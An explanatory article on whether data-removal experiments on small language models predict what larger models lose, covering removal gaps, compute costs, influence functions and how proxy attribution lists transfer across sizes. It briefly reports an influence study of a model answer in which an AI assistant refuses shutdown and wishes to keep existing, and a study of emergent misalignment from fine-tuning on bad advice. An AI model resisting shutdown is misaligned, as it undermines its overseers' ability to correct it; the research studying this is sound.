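# Whether data-removal experiments on small language models predict what frontier models would lose

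## What a removal experiment measures and why it is done on small models

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and its abilities, from translation to programming, depend on what that writing contained. In a data-removal experiment, researchers test this dependence directly by taking certain documents out of the training data, training the model again from the beginning, and looking at what the new model does worse. Some documents contain knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and a developer who leaves them out needs to know whether the model still has that knowledge. Other documents cost money to buy or clean, so developers want to know whether they improve the model.

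Nobody can afford to train the largest models many times over for such comparisons, so researchers run the comparisons on models that cost thousands or millions of times less and extrapolate to the large ones. Whether the extrapolation holds depends on what they measured and exactly what they conclude.

### Pretraining, loss and benchmark scores

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large, mostly unsorted collection of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and much else that helps prediction.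 Other stages of training follow, but OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post on the company's pretraining results, treats them mostly as ways of drawing out abilities that pretraining has already produced. This is why researchers are interested in removing pretraining documents in particular.

The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the loss: the average, over all tokens of some text that the model has not trained on, of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. At one tenth the loss is 2.30. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. (Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss.)

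Loss takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as a model improves, but OpenAI concedes that it does not correspond to any task people care about. The loss on the company's main test text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and it was not clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those values. So even a perfect forecast of a large model's loss would leave much of what the model can do unknown.

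Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, come closer to measuring what people want to know, but small models often fail them completely. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage, so guessing scores about 25%. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026), models of 51 million and 124 million parameters scored between 25.2% and 26.2%. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, 435 such models produced ten or fewer distinct accuracies, all within five questions of 24.2%. Yet the probabilities the models gave to the answers differed on every question. A removal experiment that scored these models by accuracy would find no loss of ability, whatever data the researchers had removed.

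Size is only part of the reason small models fail to show some abilities. The same work contrasts its models, trained on 1 to 6 billion tokens, with SmolLM, a 135-million-parameter model that scores about 42% on HellaSwag after almost 250 billion tokens. Training a small model for longer can sometimes be enough for an ability to appear.

When small models score near chance on a test, the usual remedy is to score them by the probability they give to the correct answer. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), small and medium models have near-random accuracy on school mathematics problems, trivia questions and programming tasks, but their prediction error on the correct answer, in bits per byte of its text, is still informative. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the same measure gave smoother trends than accuracy for models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters.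 Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found direct evidence that a model at chance level can be informative about a larger one. They trained small and large models on the same ten datasets and compared their losses. On HellaSwag and COPA, both multiple-choice tests, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with those of the large models across the datasets.

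### Counterfactual retraining and the removal gap

Reading a model's training data is not enough to tell which documents taught it what. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite GPT-2, which learned some basic French even though its developers trained it on English pages in 2019. It could have picked this up from the scraps of French that English pages occasionally quote. Anyone listing the documents behind that ability would have looked first for French ones, but the training data didn't contain any.

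Counterfactual retraining replaces the guess with a comparison. Researchers train a model on everything, train another in the same way without certain documents, and test both. The documents that they take out are the removal set, S. The difference between the two scores is the removal gap:

Δ(N) = c(N, all data) − c(N, data without S)

Here N is the model's size and c is its score on a test where higher is better. If the model trained on everything scores 61% on a set of chemistry questions and the model trained without S scores 49%, the removal gap is 12 points. The second term by itself, the filtered model's score of 49%, is the absolute level.

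When the score is a loss, lower is better, so the subtraction must be reversed, to the loss after removal minus the loss before it, for a positive gap to mean that removal did harm. Papers differ in which order they use. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of which training data matter while a model acquires a skill, reports the loss before removal minus the loss after it, so a positive value there means that the model did better without the documents.

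A removal gap belongs to a set of documents and generally cannot be divided among them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dozens of differently worded articles stating that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Removing any one article probably produces a gap close to zero, but removing all of them may make the model lose the fact. The paper describes data attribution, the family of methods that estimate each document's contribution without retraining, as a prediction that the model would no longer behave a certain way without certain examples. A removal experiment tests that prediction directly by retraining the model without those examples.

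Two runs on identical data end up slightly different if they start from different random parameters or take the documents in a different order. This seed noise can be as large as the gap the check is meant to measure, particularly when S is a small part of the data.

A less obvious problem is that the choice of c can change how large a removal's effect appears. If removal lowers the probability of a correct answer from one half to one third, the loss on that answer rises by 0.41 nats. If a better model drops from 0.99 to 0.98, its loss rises by only 0.01 nats, so the effect looks forty times weaker. But the odds of a correct answer have roughly halved in both cases, so the change in log odds, defined as ln(p/(1−p)) and measured in logits, is about 0.7 logits for each. Both scales are valid, but loss measures how much prediction error the removal added, whereas log odds measure the factor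 by which it changed the odds.

*MathaMAGICal* shows that the effect of removing data can shrink on one scale while growing on another. Its experiments divided the acquisition of a skill into four stages, from before the skill appeared until it was established, and at each stage retrained 48 times with a different 1% of the data left out. From the first stage to the last, the typical effect on the loss shrank by a factor of 44, but the loss itself fell about 600-fold. As a share of the remaining loss, the effect therefore grew from 0.08% to about 1.1%. The smaller absolute effect is not evidence that data stop mattering once a skill is in place, and a report that removal effects shrink or grow needs to state the scale used.

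### What a repeated run costs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. For the usual kind of language model it follows closely from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

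Training a model with 40 million parameters on 0.8 billion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10⁷) × (8 × 10⁸), or about 1.9 × 10¹⁷, operations. Training one with 760 million parameters on 15.2 billion tokens takes about 6.9 × 10¹⁹. The larger model has 19 times the parameters but needs about 360 times the compute, because it is also trained on 19 times as much text. Both get 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that developers often treat as the best use of a fixed amount of compute. At a fixed ratio, compute grows with the square of model size. These figures are rounded from a pair of models that Khaddaj and colleagues trained, for which they report a 370-fold difference in compute.

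By the same arithmetic, a removal study on a frontier model would be prohibitively expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A hypothetical model with two trillion parameters, trained on 42 trillion tokens, would require about that many. A modest removal study might test ten removal sets and repeat every run three times to average out seed noise. Three runs on the full data for comparison would bring the total to 33. On the 40-million-parameter model, all 33 runs together use less than a tenth of the compute of one run of the 760-million-parameter model. At the frontier, they would use 33 times the compute of the largest known training run. The most expensive runs already cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, according to estimates that Poleg's *The price of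 the frontier* draws from Epoch AI's database.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If researchers wait until hardware is cheap enough to repeat a given training run, developers will have moved on to much larger ones.

Researchers train a proxy model, one small enough or trained briefly enough for them to afford the experiment, and use it to draw conclusions about a target model, the larger one they care about. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at frontier developers also routinely use small proxies to settle questions about pretraining data, because a full-scale run for every candidate dataset would be prohibitively expensive.

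### Five claims about the larger model

Suppose a proxy model has a removal gap of 6 points for some set of documents. Those documents then matter for the capability in the proxy. The same claim about the target model can mean at least five things, which need different evidence.

The weakest useful reading is a **rank claim**, that removal sets ordered by the size of their gaps fall in the same order in the proxy and the target. The claim holds even if every gap is only a tenth as large in the target. This is often enough for a team that has to decide which of several sources to buy or clean first. Khaddaj and colleagues offer some support. On most tests, the losses of their 57-million-parameter proxies tracked those of models trained with 175 times the compute. However, they compared whole training sets of very different kinds, such as encyclopedia articles and computer code. Removal sets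 that each take a small slice out of the same data differ much less from one another, so their order can change more easily.

A **sign claim** is the inference that if removing a given set of data hurt the proxy, removing it also hurts the target. There are known cases where such an inference fails. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes filters that kept the best 3%, 10%, 30% or all of a pool of web text. The strictest filter gave the highest accuracy at small compute budgets, but progressively lighter filters overtook it as compute grew. The documents that only the lighter filters kept therefore had a negative removal gap in small models and a positive one in larger models. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) suggests that with enough compute and a short supply of text, filters designed by people may do worse than no filter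 at all.

The sign of the effect can flip even when model size stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on a public dataset and on a version of it with more near-duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, reversed which version gave better results. All of these cases involve text of middling general quality, where the gap starts near zero and a small change can reverse it. The sign should be more stable when the removed text holds most of the data's material on one subject and the test covers that subject, but this still has to be checked.

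A **size claim** predicts how much removing S will change the target model's score, for example that it will lower the score by 9 to 12 points. One proxy cannot support such a claim, because a researcher can't estimate how the gap changes with model size from a single gap. The researcher needs proxies of several sizes and a rule for extrapolating from them to the target. A size claim for one set also gives the sign of its effect if the predicted range excludes zero, and good size claims for all the sets also give their ranking.

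A **level claim** is a claim that the target model, if trained without S, would score below a stated threshold. A developer who leaves out text about pathogens needs a level claim to say that the resulting model cannot help anyone make one. The filtered model's score equals the score of the model trained on everything minus the removal gap, so a developer who already has a target model trained on everything can turn a size claim into a level claim. A developer who has trained only the filtered model can test it directly, so the proxy experiment is useful to that developer earlier, before paying for the large run.

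The last is a **document claim**, that the same documents are responsible at both sizes. It is stronger than the rank claim. A set of chemistry textbooks might have the largest gap of ten candidates in both the proxy and the target, which would support the rank claim. But the target may also have learned a lot of chemistry from patents, which nobody included among the ten candidates because a small model could learn nothing from them. Or different chapters of the textbooks may matter at each size. To support a document claim, a researcher has to search for responsible documents at the larger size too, or at least test candidates that the small model did not suggest.

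### A widening gap and a rising level

Size claims and level claims are the easiest to confuse, because a finding that removal has a larger effect in larger models sounds reassuring about the large model but need not be. Some invented figures show why. Suppose the test is a set of open questions, on which guessing earns nothing, and researchers remove the same set S at four model sizes.

| Parameters | Score, trained on everything | Score, trained without S | Removal gap | Gap in log odds |
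|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 3% | 2 points | 0.53 logits |
| 1 billion | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 0.89 logits |
| 10 billion | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 1.25 logits |
| 100 billion | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 1.85 logits |

A researcher with the first three rows can truthfully report that removal works better at scale, because the gap grows from 2 points to 30. Over the same rows, the filtered model's score rises from 3% to 40%. If the developer's threshold is 50%, the filtered model crosses it somewhere between 10 and 100 billion parameters. At 100 billion it scores higher than the 10-billion-parameter model trained on all the data, so with S removed, a model needs less than ten times as many parameters to reach the same score. The large model still acquires the capability, and whether it crosses the threshold depends on its own score, not on the size of the gap.

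In the bottom row, the gap narrows from 30 to 20 percentage points because the model trained on everything is close to 100% and has little room left to improve. The gap in log odds keeps widening, so two researchers could report opposite trends from the same four pairs of models, depending on which measure they used.

Real filtered models show the same pattern. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and compared them with unfiltered ones. They used loss for most sizes because the smaller models were too weak for medical exam questions to give any signal. The gap on medical text grew with scale. They express it as a compute slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model on medical text with about a thirtieth of the compute when whole documents were removed, and less than a seven-thousandth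 when individual medical tokens were removed. Both figures are relative to unfiltered models, and the filtered models also improved on medical text with more compute, but more slowly. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams. That result describes absolute performance at that size and doesn't show how a filtered model with a thousand times the compute would score.

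The chess experiments in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) make the two movements easier to see because the rules of chess define exactly what counts as a correct answer. Marosi and Antal trained models on records of games and withheld the training signal for one skill, replying legally when the king is in check. To compare models at the same stage of general progress, they used background loss, the prediction error on everything outside the withheld skill. As background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, the deficit of the models that had received none of this signal grew by 1.39 logits, a large increase in log odds.

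Marosi and Antal also trained models on games in which no check ever occurs. They tested these models on pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. A model that ignored the board would never get both right. The model with 9.7 million parameters preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the model with 163 million did so in 78%, compared with 93–97% for models trained with the signal. The widening gap and this rise in accuracy come from different tests and differently filtered models, so they cannot be plotted as one pair of curves. The results do show that a model can get better with size at a skill it has never seen an example of. Marosi and Antal attribute this to what they call corpus support, meaning what the rest of the training data teaches about a skill relative to what the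 skill's own examples add.

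## Choosing which documents to remove, and whether a small model's list fits a large one

A removal experiment measures the effect of the specific documents researchers remove, which they usually choose with a topic classifier, text search or data attribution. A classifier or text search returns the same list whatever the size of the model being studied. Attribution scores, however, come from one trained model, so a list made with a small proxy may omit documents that the large target depends on. A document claim is the claim that the same documents are responsible at both sizes. Whether it holds depends on how well the attribution lists from the two models agree.

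### Topic classifiers and text search

A topic classifier, often a small language model itself, scores each document by how likely it is to be about a subject such as medicine. Researchers set a cut-off and remove every document that scores above it. A low cut-off catches more of the subject but also removes documents that teach other things, which makes it harder to tell why the trained model's test score fell. The scores also reflect only what a document is about, so a classifier for French documents would have kept the English pages from which GPT-2 apparently learned its French.

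Text search takes less computation and is more specific. The standard method, BM25, ranks documents by how many words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own attribution method, TrackStar, on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. To test how passages affect the model's answer, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it more, although many of them don't state the fact and only repeat a common name or give other examples of the same relation. One extra step on a finished model is a rough substitute for leaving the passage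 out from the start, but the result shows that the passages a person would pick are often not the ones that affect the model most.

Removing even a single fact requires some awkward decisions about which sentences to delete. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tried to remove facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland from the training text of small models. They deleted every sentence that mentions both names, including under aliases. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name occurs at least 30,000 times, because deleting every mention of a name like France would remove a large share of the text and change the character of the rest. The accuracy of a model trained on Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% on the facts that its training text supported. Some answers improved because, for example, a model trained without sentences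 about Warsaw was less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. The removal gap is therefore a net figure that combines losses on some facts with gains on others.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are the most widely studied attribution method. They estimate what retraining without a document would do, using only the model that already exists. Suppose that a model with parameters θ was trained on N documents, that ℓ(z, θ) is its loss on a training document z, and that f(θ) is its loss on some test text. The estimated rise in the test loss after removing z is

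Δf(z) ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. During training, z pushes the parameters the other way, which lowers the loss on z. If training has reached a minimum, the pushes of all N documents cancel out. Removing z upsets this balance, and the remaining documents push the parameters in the direction opposite to z's push.

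How far the parameters move depends on the Hessian, H, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying the missing push by the inverse of H converts it into a movement of the parameters. The remaining documents stop that movement sooner where the loss curves steeply than where it is nearly flat. The factor 1/N appears because each document has a weight of 1/N in the average training loss. The gradient ∇f(θ) gives the slope of the test loss for each parameter. Multiplying each slope by that parameter's movement and adding the results gives the change in test loss.

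A model with a single parameter and 1,000 training documents makes the arithmetic visible. Let the slope of the document's loss be −2, the curvature of the training loss 4 and the slope of the test loss −3. Removing the document moves the parameter by (−2 ÷ 4) ÷ 1,000 = −0.0005, and the test loss rises by −3 × −0.0005 = 0.0015 nats. (Many papers give the effect of adding weight to a document instead, and so put a minus sign in front of the formula.)

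Nobody can compute H for a real model, because it has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion. The crudest approximation leaves H out and compares the two gradients directly. EK-FAC is a closer approximation that builds H from much smaller matrices for each layer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining data for one question still takes computation on the scale of pretraining itself, according to Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They instead scored a sample of 5 million documents and processed their questions in batches.

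Some of the derivation's assumptions are also false for language models, because developers stop pretraining well before a minimum and removing a large set of documents is a much bigger change than the formula describes. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss abrupt developments in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (internal mechanisms that a model uses to carry out a task). If a capability depends on such a circuit, its removal gap could be very different from the estimate.

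The scores are poor predictors of the real effects of changing the training data. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attribution methods on pretrained models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. For 256 subsets of the training data, it compared each method's predicted effect with the ground-truth effect, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The paper's own method did best, at 0.16 to 0.18. LoGRA, which uses gradients as described above, reached 0.11 to 0.13, and a simple measure of word overlap reached 0.08 to 0.10. Part of the shortfall is seed noise in the retrained models, which no method could predict. Even so, an attribution list is at best a set of candidates for a removal experiment, and researchers still have to retrain without those documents.

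### Redundant and complementary documents

Another reason for the weak correlations is that researchers usually estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' scores. This sum understates the removal gap when the documents are redundant. Removing any one of the articles on Marie Curie's birthplace has almost no effect, so the sum is close to zero, but the model may lose the fact when all of them are gone. The sum overstates the gap when documents complement each other. If a question worth 10 points can only be answered by combining a document that names a compound with another that explains how it reacts, removing either or both lowers the score by 10 points, but the individual effects add up to 20.

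Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for this. Write u(z) for H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ), the parameter movement that comes from removing z, before dividing by N. For a removal set S, let u(S) be the sum of these movements. Their estimate is

Δf(S) ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ u(S) + (1/2N²) · u(S)ᵀ H_f u(S)

The first term is the ordinary sum of scores. In the second, H_f is the curvature of the test loss, and the term expands into one contribution for every pair of documents in S. A pair's contribution is positive when the two documents move the parameters in directions that affect the test loss similarly, and negative when those directions oppose each other. If it is positive, removing both documents does more harm than the first term alone predicts. For 100 identical copies of a document, the first term is 100 times as large as for one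 copy, and the second is 10,000 times as large.

Heo and colleagues ran six small experiments, on models from logistic regression to a modest image classifier, in which they removed groups of examples chosen to be similar and retrained. In all six, the corrected estimate ranked the groups' real effects better than the plain sum did, raising the rank correlation by as much as 0.67. They also used the method to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning is further training of an already pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. The model scored 46.8% on school mathematics problems when fine-tuned on random examples, only 19.4% with the examples rated highest individually, and 52.7% with a selection that discounted overlapping examples. The examples rated highest individually tend to resemble one another, so a list of them covers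 much less than its length suggests.

If a text exists in fifty slightly different copies and the cut-off includes only ten, the model can still learn the same thing from the other forty. Researchers who use an attribution list should therefore also find and remove near-duplicates of each listed document. The correction helps with choosing between groups of moderate size, but it still assumes that parameter changes simply add up, so it too can miss what happens when a whole subject disappears from the training data.

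### Early comparisons of small and large models

The first evidence that the lists change with model size came from reading the passages on them. Grosse and colleagues asked which pretraining passages most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to go on existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, all of the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. Passages about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and an Israeli coalition government, for example, contained words such as "existing" and "continue". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages had few words in common with the answer but shared its theme. In one, a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and in another, a man is close to dying of thirst in a desert.

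This is a striking example, and the paper reports that influences are generally more abstract in larger models. If the pattern holds, a small model's list consists largely of passages that a text search could have found, and it misses the ones that matter to the large model. However, the researchers searched only a fraction of the training data and did not retrain the models without these passages. They showed that the scores change with model size, but not that the effects of removal do.

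Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same 160 billion tokens of web text, going through it twice. As models grew, and as they trained on more tokens, the most influential passages for a fact were more often ones that state the fact. This trend looks different from the shutdown example but need not contradict it, because the passage closest in meaning to a factual question is usually one that answers it. In both cases, the larger model's list contains more passages that are relevant in substance. The trend is rather encouraging for removal experiments on facts, because a search for fact-stating sentences should catch more of what a large model uses than of what a small one uses.

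The results of Ruis and colleagues complicate this. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters and the same pretraining data, on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each. The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, the opposite of the trend that Chang and colleagues observed. But the two models shared only 16 of the 40 factual questions, because the researchers chose a set for each model that it got half right and half wrong. The larger model's set may have contained more obscure facts, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of size.

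For the mathematical questions, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. They tended to demonstrate a method, for example with a formula or a piece of code, and a document that influenced one question about the slope of a line usually influenced other slope questions too. These correlations compare different questions put to the same model, so they don't measure how closely the 7-billion-parameter and 35-billion-parameter models agree when ranking the same documents.

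An older study by Khaddaj and colleagues compares model sizes directly, though for images. They computed attribution scores with image classifiers of many sizes and used them to predict how the largest would behave after training on different subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the largest model's own scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with its actual losses, and scores from models a thousand times smaller still reached 0.19. The small models were nearly as useful for prediction as the large one, though both correlations are weak. Two rankings that correlate this weakly with the truth can differ almost completely from one another, so the result can't show that both ranked the same photographs highest. Inspection did show that the most helpful and most harmful photographs for a given test image generally overlapped across sizes.

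### Tests by retraining after fine-tuning

Retraining gives a firmer answer than comparing lists, and fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat many times. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their three datasets, on cars, careers and education, each held 5,900 examples of wrong advice. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after fine-tuning on the career advice.

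They then removed a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned again, 12 times for each removal set to average out seed noise. Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

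WildGuard did better on a mixture of good and bad advice. It separated the two almost perfectly, much better than the influence scores did, but removing examples by its ratings changed the misalignment rate slightly less than removing them by influence. A topic or harm classifier can therefore find the right kind of document but be of little use for ranking those documents by how much they matter.

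The share of the data removed also mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the career advice, about 300 examples, produced a slightly higher misalignment rate than fine-tuning on the full set. Removing a fifth of such redundant data can therefore have only a limited effect, however well the examples are chosen.

To test whether the scores carry over between models, Paulo and colleagues computed them with Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. Two runs of the same model with different seeds produced rankings with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, roughly the most one could expect between two different models. On the car advice, most pairs of different models reached only 0.3 to 0.6. On the career and education advice, some pairs had negative correlations, so examples near the top of one model's ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other's.

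The retraining results were more encouraging than those correlations. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with other models' scores, removing the most influential examples generally still led to less misalignment than removing the least influential ones, though the difference was mostly smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Tests with Qwen and Llama models as the targets gave similar results. Transfer also depended on its direction. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the smallest model's scores worked best on the 3-billion-parameter model, and the 3-billion model's scores worked best on the 7-billion one. The 14-billion model's scores also worked best on the 7-billion model, but produced only half the difference that the 7-billion model's own scores did. Scores from the same family had no clear advantage, and the best scores for a model sometimes came from a model of a different family and size.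 Researchers therefore have no simple rule for choosing a proxy, such as taking the next smaller model in the same family.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, measured how much the lists overlap. They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 general examples and ranked the examples by their influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples and 49.5% of their bottom 1,600, well above the 2.5% or so expected from two random sets of this size. Still, a researcher who used the small model's top list would miss more than half of the large model's. The ranking from Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model from a different family, differed more from the others, with between 12% and 15% of its bottom examples appearing at the top of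 the other models' rankings.

Luo and colleagues then used the 1-billion model's ranking to choose examples for the three larger models, and it generally worked much better than a random choice. In this test, they kept the questions in the chosen examples and rewrote the answers to teach the model to abstain or to comply. The result therefore does not show that a small model can choose which examples to delete for a larger one. Deleting examples had no reliable advantage over deleting random ones, even when a model's own ranking had picked them. In a related experiment on refusing harmful requests, the 7-billion model scored 0.792 on one set of harmful prompts when trained on all its data. It scored 0.784 after losing the examples ranked most helpful, and 0.763 after losing a random set of the same size.

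The amount of data removed may explain the contrast with the bad-advice experiments. Removing a fifth of a dataset whose examples all push the model in the same direction is a far larger intervention than removing 2.5% of a broad mixture. But doubling the share to 5% did not help Luo and colleagues, so the amount is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Evidence from pretraining

In fine-tuning, the model already has most of its abilities, and the examples mainly change when and how it uses them. It is harder to tell whether the pretraining documents that build an ability also keep their rank across model sizes, and there is less evidence on this.

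Sindlinger and colleagues started from documents whose importance they could verify. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, removed all the sentences that show it, and pretrained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. Where the full model preferred the correct sentence in a test pair and the filtered model did not, they took the removed sentences to be responsible. Then they checked whether influence functions, applied to the full model, ranked those sentences highest. They used GPT-2-type models, an early and small design, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

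Removal worked well for some of the rules. Words such as "anymore" normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". After removal, the largest model's accuracy on this rule fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The influence rankings were less dependable. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten sentences ranked most influential showed the relevant rule. The figure was at most 51% for "anymore" and similar words, at most 35% for facts, and 30% for the choice between "himself" and "herself". Plain text search found the right sentences for "himself" and "herself" every time, but in most other cases it did worse than the best influence method.

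Most of the other highly ranked sentences were at least related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", even though it doesn't contain "himself". A filter that looks only for the rule itself would leave such sentences in the training data. For "himself" and "herself", the models trained on more text had a smaller share of direct examples at the top of their lists and more related constructions. This fits the pattern in the shutdown example, where the larger model draws on less literal matches. For the other rules, the differences were modest. Each result comes from a single seed. The models trained on more text were also larger, so the effects of size and training length cannot be separated.

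The test measures whether a ranking recovers documents that are known to matter. It does not measure the effect of removing the ranking's own top documents, and it did not involve applying one model's list to another. The closest evidence in pretraining on whether a list transfers between models is a second experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues. They computed attribution scores with language models of 125 million to 760 million parameters, used each set of scores to select training data, and pretrained a 760-million-parameter model on each selection. On tests of reading comprehension and of predicting the last word of a passage, every selection did much better than random data. The benefit began to shrink only when the scoring model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. Small models could therefore find useful pretraining text for a model six times their size. This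 success carries over to removal only in part, because a selection can succeed with any sufficiently good set of documents, while a removal set has to contain nearly all the documents that teach the capability.

### Using a proxy's list in a removal experiment

Using a proxy's attribution scores to select the removal set biases the comparison between model sizes. Some documents score high only because of randomness in the proxy's training run. Even two runs of the same model rank documents differently, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 in the bad-advice experiments. The target model's training doesn't share that randomness, and the documents most important to it may not be on the list. Its removal gap is therefore likely to be smaller than the proxy's, even if it depends just as much on the capability's training data. A researcher comparing the two gaps could then wrongly conclude that capabilities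 are harder to remove from larger models.

A topic classifier or a fixed search rule avoids this bias because neither uses the proxy, so it is the safer choice for learning how the gap changes with size. Attribution is more useful for finding what the rule missed. Researchers can read the top-ranked documents that the classifier left in, and widen the rule if those documents teach the capability. They should compute the rankings with the largest model they can. Grosse and colleagues scored samples of pretraining data for a 52-billion-parameter model, and Ruis and colleagues did so for a 35-billion-parameter model, both without retraining the model. Researchers then have to remove the same widened set at every model size and compare the effect with that of removing an equally large random set, much as Yu and colleagues use retrained models as controls for attribution scores.

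## Whether small models rank training sets in the same order as large ones

The removal that most harms a small model may not be the one that most harms a large model, even if researchers remove exactly the same documents at every model size. A rank claim requires the order to be the same at both sizes. At each size, researchers subtract every filtered model's score from the same full-data score, so ranking removal sets by their gaps is the same as ranking the filtered training sets by their scores. This makes general evidence on how well small models rank training sets relevant, and there is a lot of it because data teams constantly have to choose between training sets. The small and large models' rankings agree well when the sets are very different and less well when they are similar, and the sets in a removal experiment are almost identical.

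### Losses on ten training sets

Khaddaj and colleagues compared ten training sets that cover a very wide range of text. Six are natural collections: scientific preprints, other academic papers, books, Wikipedia, the text files that accompany software projects, and a broad mixture of online sources. Algorithms selected the other four from web pages. Three were chosen to improve a model's performance on particular tests, and the fourth was made by running one of the algorithms in reverse to collect the documents that should harm performance most.

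The researchers trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on these sets, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and measured their losses on six test sets. For each test set, this gives ten losses for the small model and ten for the large one. If the correlation between the two groups of losses is close to 1, training sets that produce a low loss in the small model also do so in the large one.

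On four of the six test sets, the correlation stayed high even for the smallest proxies, which trained with 370 times less compute than the largest model. Two of these test sets are general text, and the other two are HellaSwag and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The correlation was lower on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, and on TriviaQA, which asks for facts from memory. Proxies closer in size to the large model generally matched it better. (The paper is inconsistent about the proxy in its main comparison. The main text gives it 57 million parameters and 175 times less compute than the large model, and the appendix gives 80 million and 85 times less.)

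An average over thousands of questions can hide disagreement about individual ones, so Khaddaj and colleagues also compared the ten losses separately for each question. The small and large models' losses correlated highly on the great majority of HellaSwag questions, but less strongly on many SQuAD questions. This matters for removal experiments because a test of one narrow capability may contain only a few dozen questions, too few for such disagreements to average out.

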